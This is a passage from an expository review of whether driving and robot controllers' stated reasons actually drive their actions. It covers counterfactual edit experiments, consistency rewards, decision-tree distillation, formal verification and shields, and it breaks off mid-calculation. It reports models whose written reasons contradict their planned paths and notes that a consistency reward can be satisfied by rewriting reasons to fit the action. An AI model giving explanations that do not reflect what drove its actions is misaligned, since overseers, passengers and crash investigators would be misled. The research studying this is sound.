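People can also learn from experience when to rely on a system, without explanations. In another part of the quiz, players could silence an AI teammate that kept answering wrongly. Their decisions depended mostly on how accurate it had been recently, and they gained 79 per cent of the points they would have gained by silencing it at the perfect times. They usually acted too late, after the teammate had already lost them points. However, quiz players find out after each question whether a teammate was right, whereas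 someone supervising a safety-relevant system may wait months to see a dangerous error. By then, the developer may have retrained the policy, so that its weaknesses are no longer the ones the supervisor has learned to watch for.

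## Do the reasons a learned controller gives drive what it does?

In the driving models tested so far, the reasons a model writes usually influence the path it plans, but much less than the camera images do. In at least one model, this influence depends little on what the words mean. This matters to anyone who judges a car's driving by its explanations, as the passengers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues did, and to a crash investigator who finds "slowing for the cyclist" in a log.

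### Explanations produced afterwards

Many opaque controllers output no reasons, so engineers use post-hoc explanations such as saliency maps, which colour each part of the camera image according to how much it affected the action. To make one, an engineer can calculate how much the action *a* would change if pixel *i* became slightly brighter, which is the derivative ∂*a*/∂*oᵢ*, or cover one patch of the image at a time and rerun the policy. The highlighted chest X-rays that failed to alert clinicians to biased models were explanations of this general kind.

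A saliency map shows which parts of the image the policy was sensitive to, but not what it identified there. If the map highlights a cyclist, the policy may have recognised the cyclist or mistaken a red jacket for a brake light. The map can also miss the cause of an action, because it is computed from the derivative of the policy's output. If the car is already braking as hard as it can, making the cyclist slightly brighter changes nothing, so the cyclist may stay dark on the map even if the policy braked because of them.

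Another method is to fit a surrogate model, a simple model *g* that imitates the policy near one observation. It might be a weighted sum of a few named features. The engineer makes many small variations *o′* of the observation, records the policy's output for each, and chooses the *g* that minimises Σ *w*(*o′*)[π(*o′*) − *g*(*o′*)]², where *w* is larger for variations closer to the original. From the feature weights in *g*, the engineer might then infer, for example, that the distance to the cyclist accounted for most of the braking.

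But a surrogate copies only the policy's outputs, and it may use different features to produce them. Suppose a policy brakes for crosswalk stripes, and cyclists and stripes always appear together in the variations. A surrogate with "cyclist" among its features but not "stripes" could match the policy perfectly on those variations and still give the wrong reason for braking. It would also wrongly predict braking for a cyclist on a road without stripes.

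### Reasons written before the action

Vision-language-action models write their reasons before they output a path, so the text can affect the path. Given a scene *x*, made up of camera images, the car's recent motion and any instructions, the model first generates a text *c* with probability *p*(*c* | *x*). It then generates a path *a* with probability *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*). Because the path is also conditioned on *x*, the model can use the images directly and ignore the text. If the images are enough to reproduce what a human driver did, training on recorded drives does little to make the model use the text. The text may therefore omit information in the images that affected the path.

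Models differ in how they connect the reasoning text to the path. AutoVLA generates its reasoning and then its actions in one continuous sequence. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models generate a single sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", and pass it to a separate path generator. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene and compresses the result into one internal signal for its planner. In OmniDrive, the planner does not receive the reasoning, so changing the text could not change the path.

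The explanations these models learn from are also often written after the event. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini model to write justifications for recorded drives. They gave Gemini the camera image and the car's path and speed over the next six seconds, and instructed it to justify the manoeuvre without mentioning the path or speed. A driving model that imitates such text learns to write plausible reasons, which may not be the reasons the human driver had.

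### Changing the reason and watching the path

The standard test of faithfulness is to change the stated reason while holding the scene fixed, and see whether the action changes. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) applied this test to AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo.

They edited each model's own text in five ways:

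- **Negate** uses a fixed template to reverse the decision. "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" becomes a statement that the path is clear and the car should proceed at its current speed.
- **Mistake** has a language model rewrite the decision more freely, for example from nudging left to nudging right.
- **Swap** inserts a decision that belongs to a different scene.
- **Delete** removes the text.
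- **Filler** replaces it with meaningless characters of the same length.

A path may shift a little whenever the wording changes, even if the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its own reasoning and measured Δ = *d*(edit) − *d*(paraphrase), where *d* is the average distance between matching points on the new and original paths. If a negation moved the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3, Δ would be 0.6 metres. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

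They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 recorded driving events from PhysicalAI-AV, a dataset in the format the Alpamayo models expect. The table gives Δ in metres, and its last column shows the effect of blanking the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
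| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

The paths of AutoVLA and ORION depend much more on whether the text is there than on what it means. On average, deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved their paths about 16 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did, while changing its meaning moved them about 3 per cent as much. When the mistake edit gave ORION a contrary decision, its path moved no more than when the text was paraphrased.

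Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its stated reason had almost no effect, but all three edits that changed the reason's meaning moved the path, by 14 to 19 per cent of the camera effect. The older Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly only to the mistake edit. Testing deletion alone would have suggested that AutoVLA relies on its reasons and Alpamayo-1.5 does not.

Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasons and actions as weak, but they compare it with the effect of blanking the cameras, which is an extreme standard. The mistake edit moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path about 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which could matter a lot on a busy road. However, the measure records only how far the path moved, so a car that swerved right when the new text called for a left turn would score as well as one that turned left.

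### Words that match the path without steering it

Manalu and colleagues also compared each model's unedited text with its own path. In scenes where the text committed the car to going left or right, they checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 such scenes on DriveLM and in 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5 matched in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, which is no better than chance.

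This may be too harsh on the Alpamayo models, whose sentences are often about a small nudge around an obstacle. When Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to label drives, they warned it that a car's path on a curving road moves sideways even if the car stays in its lane. A nudge to the left on a right-hand bend would therefore count as contradicting the model's sentence. But the same problem should also affect AutoVLA somewhat, and the gap between the models is very large.

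So the model whose text best predicts its path is little affected by what the text means. Its text and path can agree without either influencing the other, because the images shape both. The model that responds most to the meaning of its text often takes a path that contradicts it.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found the same thing in ORION, using a driving simulator at Uber. ORION's text and path agreed about whether to speed up, slow down or hold speed in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the situation. The researchers then replaced the text with their own. For an empty road, they wrote some passages to make the car brake and one to make it accelerate. Only the passage calling for acceleration made the car brake more than usual.

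Next they took a text that ORION had produced when it actually braked and inserted it at every step of an ordinary drive. This shortened the planned path in 82 per cent of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds. Shuffling the words at random barely changed the effect, and replacing every word with "depicts" nearly doubled it. The text was affecting the planned path, but through some quirk of training that no passenger could have guessed from reading it.

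A model's text and its planned path can also disagree after the scene changes. In a further test, Manalu and colleagues took three of the models (not ORION) and identified the object that each model's text gave as its reason, such as a parked truck. They used an image editor to remove the object and its shadows and reflections from the camera frames, checked the results by hand, and ran the model again. The new text consistently stopped mentioning the missing object, an encouraging result because it shows that the text responds to what is in view. But the path did not always change to match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the planned path stayed roughly the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

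### Conflicting results on Alpamayo-1.5

Nguyen and colleagues got much stronger effects from Alpamayo-1.5 than from ORION. On an empty simulated road, inserting a sentence about a car ahead shortened the planned path over two seconds by 0.39 metres, and a sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres. A sentence telling the car to accelerate lengthened the path slightly. When they kept inserting the sentence about a car ahead as the vehicle drove, it covered 20 metres less than usual in 5.9 seconds. On another route, the model reported speed bumps and animals that weren't there and got stuck in all four attempts. It finished every time when they inserted the acceleration sentence.

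*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the reasoning of Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model, had no effect on the paths it planned. The researchers gave the model a real scene in which the car was accelerating through a green light, and replaced its reasoning with one of five rationales, which called for caution, emergency braking, fast acceleration, a left turn or a right turn. The planned paths stayed close together. The rationales also had no effect on another driving model, OpenREAD, as long as it had camera images, but its paths began to spread out when the researchers hid the images.

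Chembu and colleagues used only one scene for this test, so it is much weaker evidence than the test by Manalu and colleagues, which used hundreds of events. It is also odd that Alpamayo-1.5 did not respond to the text even when it had no other information. A fault in how the inserted text reached the path generator would produce the same result. Nguyen and colleagues checked for such faults by reinserting the model's own text, which changed nothing, as it should.

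The simulator used by Nguyen and colleagues creates the opposite bias. Alpamayo-1.5 learned from real footage, so its vision probably works less well on simulated images, which would give the text more influence. They therefore treat their effect sizes as upper limits. They also found that the text's influence depended on how conspicuous the obstacle was. Manalu and colleagues used familiar footage and many scenes, so their results are probably the best guide to this model. They found that its reasons are one of several influences on its driving.

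### What a weak effect can mean

A controller may use a reason it gives even if removing that reason doesn't change what it does. Imagine a car that brakes if either its images or its text indicates a pedestrian. When a pedestrian is in plain view, the car brakes even if the text is deleted or replaced with "the road is clear". On an empty road, text that falsely reports a pedestrian stops the car. An experimenter who tested only one of these scenes would conclude either that the text has no effect or that it determines whether the car brakes. Alpamayo-1.5 may work partly like this, since deleting its text doesn't change its actions but contradicting it does.

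For the same reason, showing that a model can learn to drive without text proves little. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing written reasoning barely lowers the quality of driving plans, while removing information about the car's motion and route lowers it sharply. As Manalu and colleagues point out, the experiment compared models trained with and without reasoning. A model that has learned to use its text might still depend on it.

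If redundancy is part of the explanation, text should matter most where the images leave the decision open. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, using a simulated robot arm whose controller writes out its reasoning before each burst of movement. In one set of ten tasks, the same table of objects was compatible with every goal, so only language could specify the robot's goal. They corrupted the instruction by swapping object names, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". The controller then either reasoned from the corrupted instruction or received the reasoning it would have written from the original one.

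The correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, but success remained 38 points below normal. When the instruction was right and only the reasoning was wrong, success fell by 20.8 points. Wrong reasoning lowered success less in three other sets of tasks, where the scene determined more of the decision. By analogy, a driving model's text might have little influence at a red light and more when the images are ambiguous, but the driving experiments have not separated these cases.

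Another weakness of the tests is that the edits create inputs unlike the training data. In training, the text nearly always fits the images, but an edit can pair a sentence about an empty road with a picture of a pedestrian. The model's reaction to this mismatch may be poor evidence of how it normally uses text. The swap edit partly avoids the problem because it uses real sentences from other scenes, so the wording is familiar, but the combination of sentence and image is still new.

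### Training words and path to agree

One response to these failures is to reward a model in training when its words and its path agree. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a reward for the quality of the reasoning, its consistency with the action, and the quality of the path. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released version of Alpamayo-R1 learned only from examples, while version 1.5 also went through this kind of reinforcement learning. Both they and Nguyen and colleagues found that version 1.5 responded more to its text. The reward might explain this, but Nguyen and colleagues report that version 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. Version 1.5 was no better than its predecessor at going in the direction it had stated.

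Robot developers have tried similar methods. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) describes one that rewards a robot if its movement and the predicted result both match its written plan. *ARC* (2026) reports that after training on text linking each action to its intended effect, a robot's action module gave more weight to the text. This is encouraging, but the module could give the text more weight and still not do what the text describes.

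Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, because a model may drive better after producing text even if it doesn't use the text's meaning. To see whether the two occur together in practice, the researchers had an annotator compare 200 pairs of responses from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. Steering improved most reliably when the reasoning had improved too, but the planned path often got closer to the human driver's even when the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse.

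They then trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to catch inconsistencies. Their own driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre such as "yield" before it outputs a path. The critic estimates the probability that each of five links holds:

1. The description fits the image.
2. The justification fits the description.
3. The manoeuvre fits the justification.
4. The path fits the manoeuvre.
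5. The path fits the justification.

The driving model's reward was its path accuracy plus the logarithm of each of these probabilities and a small incentive to use the right format. A link to which the critic assigns a probability of 1 leaves the reward unchanged, since log 1 = 0, while a link with a probability of 0.1 lowers it by about 2.3 points.

On about 20,000 German driving scenes, the resulting model's output was consistent 61.4 per cent of the time. The figure was 57.5 per cent for a version whose reward compared its reasoning with reference reasoning, and 43.4 per cent for one that aimed only at an accurate path. Foutter and colleagues report these differences as gains in faithfulness of 4 and 18 per cent, though they are percentage points. The improvement slightly reduced accuracy, raising the average path error from 4.17 to 4.32 metres.

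The gains are in consistency as judged by Gemini, which also supplied the critic's training labels. Four people checked 100 examples and mostly agreed with Gemini, so the labels are not arbitrary, but a model can still learn to produce what a particular judge rates highly. The improved model was also worse than the 57.5 per cent version at describing what was in the image, and its advantage came from the links between its words and its path.

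To test rare dangers, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded to it correctly in 7.6 per cent of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6 per cent (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. They report this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but both models failed in nearly every scene. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield and then planned to steer without slowing down.

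Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it. If a model's path came only from its stated reasons, the path would have to fit them, so a mismatch shows that something else affected it. But a model could also choose its path from the images, then write reasons to suit, and pass all five checks. A reward for consistency does not distinguish these cases, because the model can earn it by changing either its driving or its stated reasons to make the two match. Foutter and colleagues also tried a reward based on swapping in other reasons, which comes closer to testing whether the reasons cause the path. The model trained with that reward was 43.9 per cent consistent, hardly better than with a reward for accuracy alone.

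Rewarding consistency may make a model worse at reasoning about cause and effect. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models thousands of questions about cause and effect in traffic, such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. Alpamayo-1.5 got 36.9 per cent right, which is below chance, while a general-purpose model from the family it was built on got 70.6 per cent. They suspect that the consistency reward taught Alpamayo-1.5 to produce only explanations that suit ordinary driving. OpenREAD, which was rewarded for correct answers whether or not they matched its path, scored only 2.3 points below its parent model. But this explanation rests on comparing three driving models that differ in many other ways.

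### Making the words binding

Other developers have replaced free text with output the path generator can act on directly. *XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, describes a model that writes two to six terms from a fixed vocabulary, such as "decelerate" or "yield to a hazard". XPeng estimates that producing the terms takes at most 66 milliseconds, within the 83 available for each decision, while a long explanation could take about 300. The planned paths were also more accurate than those of a model that wrote no reasoning, especially in lane changes, where the average sideways error at the end of six seconds fell from 1.62 metres to 0.65.

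XPeng calls this reasoning executable, but it did not test whether changing the terms changes the path. The path generator still has access to the images, so its path could in principle be unaffected by the terms, as AutoVLA's is largely unaffected by the meaning of its text. The terms are also less informative than a sentence. An investigator cannot tell from "Yield to a hazard" which hazard the model had detected.

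Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, made the model's decision a commitment that a simple rule can check against the planned path. The model chooses to stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, and adds a target, such as the speed it will reach. The rule then classifies the planned path in the same terms. For example, a path counts as stopping if the car's final speed is below 0.5 metres per second.

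In ordinary recordings, each scene comes with one decision and one path, so a planner can learn to predict the path from the scene alone and ignore the decision. Zhang and colleagues added paths for the other safe and legal decisions in the same scene by replaying the recorded route at different speeds. Because the scene no longer determined the path, the planner had to use the decision to get the path right. When the researchers left out these extra paths, the share of moments when the path contradicted the decision rose from 2 to 25 per cent.

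In the finished system, the decision and the planned path disagreed only 1.8 per cent of the time on ten simulated routes. In an earlier model, MindDrive, they disagreed 83.5 per cent of the time on the full set of routes. In one simulated drive, MindDrive's text described holding a slow or moderate speed while its plan was to accelerate, and the car hit a pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues also tested the link by forcing the decision to a different value. Their planner followed the new decision at least 99 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 30 per cent for MindDrive. This is much better evidence that the decision drives the plan than agreement alone. The planner had trained on alternative decisions, so the forced ones were not unlike those it had seen before.

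The commitment did not make the driving worse. The new system scored 78.5 on a standard simulator test, and MindDrive scored 73.2 on the same equipment. But the commitment covers only speed, and the planner has learned to keep it but is not guaranteed to. It also applies only to the current plan, and the car makes a new plan at every step. What the car did over the next three seconds differed from the stated decision 52.4 per cent of the time, so a pedestrian who could read "slowing down" on a display would not know whether the car was about to slow down.

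Even if the car's path always follows the decision the model committed to, this can show only that the car slowed because the model had decided to slow. To explain why the model decided that, someone would have to run the same kind of test one step earlier, by changing what the model reported about the road and seeing whether its decision changed.

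## Can a controller be inspected or constrained without relying on its stated reasons?

Engineers can check or limit a learned controller without relying on its explanations of itself. They can replace its neural network with rules short enough to read, prove that its actions stay within set limits, or add a simple component that overrides it. These methods work well on small problems where the inputs are a few meaningful numbers, such as a distance and a speed, but much less well on a car that steers from camera images.

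### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests. A braking tree might check whether the gap ahead is under 20 metres, then whether the speed is over 10 m/s, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which specifies an action. Anyone who has the tree and the observation can retrace the tests that produced the action.

Trees are hard to train by trial and error. Network training works by making many small improvements, but a small change to a tree's threshold usually either changes nothing or sends the car down a different branch. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore trained a network first and had a tree imitate it. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

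1. Train a neural policy by reinforcement learning, and estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the network after that.
2. Run the network in a simulator and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each state with the action the network would choose there.
4. Weight each state by the most that a mistake could cost, which is the value of the network's own choice minus the value of the worst available action.
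5. Draw a sample in proportion to these weights and fit a tree to it.
6. Run the new tree in the simulator, add the states it reaches to the data, and repeat from step 3. After the last round, keep the best tree.

Step 6 matters because a tree makes mistakes that the network never makes, and these lead to situations the network never encountered. The weights in step 4 keep the tree from wasting branches on situations where the choice of action makes little difference. On an empty road it hardly matters whether a car is doing 14 or 15 m/s, but ten metres behind a stopped lorry the wrong action is disastrous. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score, while an older algorithm without the weights needed 7,967.

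In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied ten published neural policies into decision trees of at most 1,024 leaves. The table compares some of their results with VIPER's. HalfCheetah and Walker2d are simulated robots that learn to run and walk. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Source | Leaves | Network's score | Tree's score |
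|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Bastani and colleagues | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| HalfCheetah | Bastani and colleagues | about 4,900 | 4,189 | 4,014 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

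The losses range from nothing to more than half. In LunarLander the tree outperformed the network it copied, perhaps because the network had fitted quirks of its training. The two HalfCheetah losses, 4 per cent and 44 per cent, are not directly comparable, because the older tree was nearly five times as large and copied a much slower runner.

Some of this loss may come from copying the policy rather than from using a tree. A small tree that has to imitate a complicated policy can use up its branches on details that earn little reward. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) instead searches directly for the tree that earns the most reward. Earlier exact searches handled problems with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states and trees five to seven tests deep. SPOT is about ten times faster, but it still needs a list of every state and the probability of moving from each to the next, which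 nobody has for a city street. Imitation remains more common. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 17 works that copy an opaque policy into a decision tree and ten that train one directly.

### How large a tree can people read?

A decision tree with 1,024 leaves is explicit, but nobody could take it in as a whole. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites a psychological limit of about seven items at once, give or take two. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) similarly cites five to nine conditions as the longest explanation people can follow.

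Direct tests of how well people understand classification trees have used only small ones. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), 69 people answered questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. Asked to explain how a tree had classified a case, data-mining experts were right 96 per cent of the time and students 83 per cent. When the task was to discover something unusual in the data, which requires reading most of the tree, experts scored 89 per cent and students 64 per cent. People took longer when the answer lay deeper in the tree, and they rated trees with more leaves as harder. But on average they didn't rate even the largest trees as difficult, so the experiment doesn't show how large a tree can get before people can no longer understand it. The limit is probably somewhere between a dozen leaves and a few hundred.

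Whether a controller can be inspected also depends on what the inspector wants to know. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the effort of working out one action from the effort of reading the whole policy. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves is ten tests deep. A crash investigator could follow those ten tests in a few minutes, but a regulator asked to approve the tree would have to consider all 1,024 outcomes.

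Ringer and Tokic's method prunes a tree by counting how often the policy visits each node and removing the least visited ones. It then reruns the policy and undoes the cut if the score has fallen too far. On one version of LunarLander, a tree cut from 1,024 leaves to 32 still achieved 78 per cent of the network's score. Ringer and Tokic did not test the pruned trees on readers. Pruning could also make a controller less safe, because the branches that handle emergencies are among the least visited, and removing them will lower the score only if emergencies occur in the test runs.

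A decision tree that people can read helps them predict what a controller will do. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a study in which 231 people predicted an agent's actions more accurately from a tree than from a written description, although they preferred the written description.

A readable tree justifies the strong claim that the car braked because particular tests came out as they did, but only if the tree itself controls the car. If a network controls the car and the tree only describes the network, the tree is another post-hoc explanation and may be wrong about the case in question.

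A tree is also readable only if its tests refer to things people understand, such as the positions of objects. A tree that tested the brightness of individual pixels would be no easier to understand than a network. Kohler and colleagues made about 40,000 simplified policies, including trees, linear formulas and very small networks. No type was best on every task, and none could play the game Seaquest, whose 180 input numbers were already the positions of objects. VIPER's Pong tree was also given object positions. A tree for driving would need another program to turn images into descriptions such as "cyclist, 12 metres ahead", and that program would almost certainly be a neural network that no one could read.

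### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start. An explanation that always agreed with a black box would make the black box unnecessary. One that agrees 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which.

Rudin rejects the common objection that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 inputs but is no more accurate than three rules about age and past offences. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the best and worst algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. But because the team could read the models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting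 these improved the predictions significantly.

The main reply is that the effect of requiring interpretability on accuracy depends on the problem. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) gives a theoretical explanation, treating interpretability as a restriction on which models a developer may choose. The best model in a restricted set can't be better than the best model overall. But a developer with limited data won't find the best model overall, and a larger set offers more ways to fit noise. Restricting the set can therefore raise the lowest achievable error while reducing the error from choosing a poor model from the set, and either effect can be larger. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) supports Rudin, arguing that data in fields such as criminal justice and lending are noisy enough to cast doubt on the assumption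 that black boxes are more accurate. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), there is a trade-off only when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

Measured performance gaps between opaque and interpretable models on tabular data are mostly small. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which the best opaque method beat the main interpretable one by less than 5 per cent on average. It also cites a study of real policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

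Controllers are a harder case for Rudin's claim because every action affects what the controller faces next, so a small difference in each decision can add up. She makes the claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features. She accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing performance. The tree experiments don't contradict her on control tasks with a few clean inputs. But the losses on the walking and running robots show that requiring a readable policy can greatly reduce performance, at least with current methods, and for a car a less capable policy may itself be a safety problem.

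Another reply to Rudin is that interpretable models may not be easier to understand. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes user studies in which people also rated a neural network with added explanations as understandable. This is weak evidence, since people's opinions of explanations have been a poor guide to whether the explanations helped them.

### Splitting the reward into named parts

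A controller trained by reward can remain a neural network and still reveal what it is trading off. Suppose the designers build the reward from separate parts for progress, collisions and comfort. The controller can then learn a separate estimate *Q*ᵢ for each part, and choose the action with the highest total, *Q* = Σ*Q*ᵢ. The difference between two actions is the sum of the differences in each part. In this invented example, a car is approaching a cyclist:

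| Expected future reward | Brake hard | Brake gently | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Avoiding a collision ahead | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Comfort | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| **Total** | **2** | **0.5** | **+1.5** |

The car brakes hard because its controller predicts a gain of 5 points from a lower risk of collision, which outweighs a predicted loss of 3.5 in progress and comfort. Unlike a sentence written by a language model, these numbers determined the choice. An engineer could also see from them that the reward does not include the risk of being hit from behind, so the motorcyclist following the car had no influence on the decision.

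This lets the designers defend or criticise the trade-off, but not the estimates behind it. The table doesn't show why the network predicted that gentle braking would lose 6 points to collisions. The network might have mispredicted the cyclist's path or misclassified a signpost as a cyclist, and the table would look the same. The method also can't be applied to controllers trained by imitating human drivers, because they have no reward to split.

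Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) point out in *xSRL* that ordinary reward decomposition doesn't suit controllers that handle safety separately from the task reward. They train two estimators for a finished policy, one for future task reward and one for the future cost of breaking safety constraints. The second has the form *Q*risk = E[Σγᵗ*c*ₜ], where *c*ₜ is the cost of a violation at step *t*. The policy never used this estimate, so the estimate predicts the consequences of the policy's choices but doesn't explain why the policy made them.

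That can still help a developer find weak spots. Shefin and colleagues used their explanations to decide when to interfere with a policy's actions. Interfering half the time made the policy about 72 per cent less safe, and adding a shield and a safe backup policy then made it much safer. The estimates helped ordinary users less. In a study of how well people understood the policies, those who saw the new explanations were about as accurate as those who saw an older map of the policy without the estimates.

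### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification checks whether a network's output π(*o*) stays in a stated safe set *Y* for every input *o* in a stated region *X*. Testing can't guarantee this, because even after a million tested situations the network may fail in the next one. For a braking network, an engineer might ask whether it commands at least 5 m/s² of braking for every gap between 5 and 20 metres and every speed between 10 and 15 m/s. A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in *X* for which the output is outside *Y*. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the claim.

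This is possible because many networks consist of simple units. A common type, the ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs to get a number *z* and outputs *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For any given set of positive units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But *n* units can be on (positive) or off in up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Verifiers therefore try to rule out many patterns at once. If *z* = 2*x* − *y*, with *x* between 1 and 2 and *y* between 0 and 1, then *z* is always between 1 and 4, and the verifier can skip every pattern in which that unit is off.

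The standard historical example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original version looked up advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which was too large for the aircraft's computers, so researchers compressed it into 45 neural networks of 300 hidden units each. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues built a verifier called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks, including that a network will never advise "no action" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. They proved some of the properties and found violations of others, but the verifier timed out on a few.

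ACAS Xu suited this method because its designers could describe a dangerous situation with five numbers. But the proofs covered only the advice given at one moment, so they did not show that the aircraft would never collide. A proof about collisions must also include how each action changes the situation.

Bastani and colleagues produced such a proof for a toy version of Pong, in which a paddle keeps a ball off the bottom of the screen. The motion was simple enough to write as equations. They aimed to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, so that the player never loses. Their decision tree had only 31 nodes and had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the verifier found a case the tests had missed, in which the ball starts near the edge, the paddle wobbles and the ball may get past. They added one test to the top of the tree, reran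 the verifier and proved that the repaired version never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

The tree also made checking much faster. Bastani and colleagues measured how far they could shift the inputs of an ordinary Pong policy before its action changed. For the 769-node tree, the measurement took under three seconds per situation. For a neural policy, Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

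Newer verifiers are far better and, in the annual competition VNN-COMP, handle image networks with millions of parameters. But the region they check is typically one image plus tiny changes to its pixels, and checking a controller over a wide range of situations is still hard. Kohler and colleagues found that verification time rose steeply with size even among networks with at most two layers of 16 units, whereas vision-language-action models have billions of parameters. More fundamentally, an engineer can't write down the set of all images that contain a cyclist, so there is no region *X* over which to prove that the car will brake.

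Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, studied more complicated controllers. They trained teams of five to seven simulated drones to search a 20-by-20 grid while sending each other learned messages. They then copied each drone's network into a decision tree of about 1,800 leaves and checked 18 properties of the trees, of which 16 held. The estimated chance of a collision was 0.3 per cent, below the limit of 1 per cent.

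This is much weaker than the Pong proof. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 per cent of the time. If disagreements were independent, a tree and its network would agree throughout a 100-step flight only about 12 per cent of the time. Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the original networks and found that the rates differed from the verified ones by less than 0.6 percentage points, which is good evidence but not proof. They also checked drones in pairs, using 1,000 sample flights to estimate how the other drones would behave, and added up the collision risks. For seven drones, they put the worst-case error from these estimates at 1.68 percentage points, which contradicts their conclusion that the total stays well below 1 per cent.

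### Overruling the controller

A shield needs no understanding of the policy. Imagine a car travelling at *v* = 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take τ = 0.1 seconds to respond and then slow it by *b* = 6 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

*D*(*v*) = *v*τ + *v*²/2*b* = 1.5 + 18.75 = 20.25 metres.

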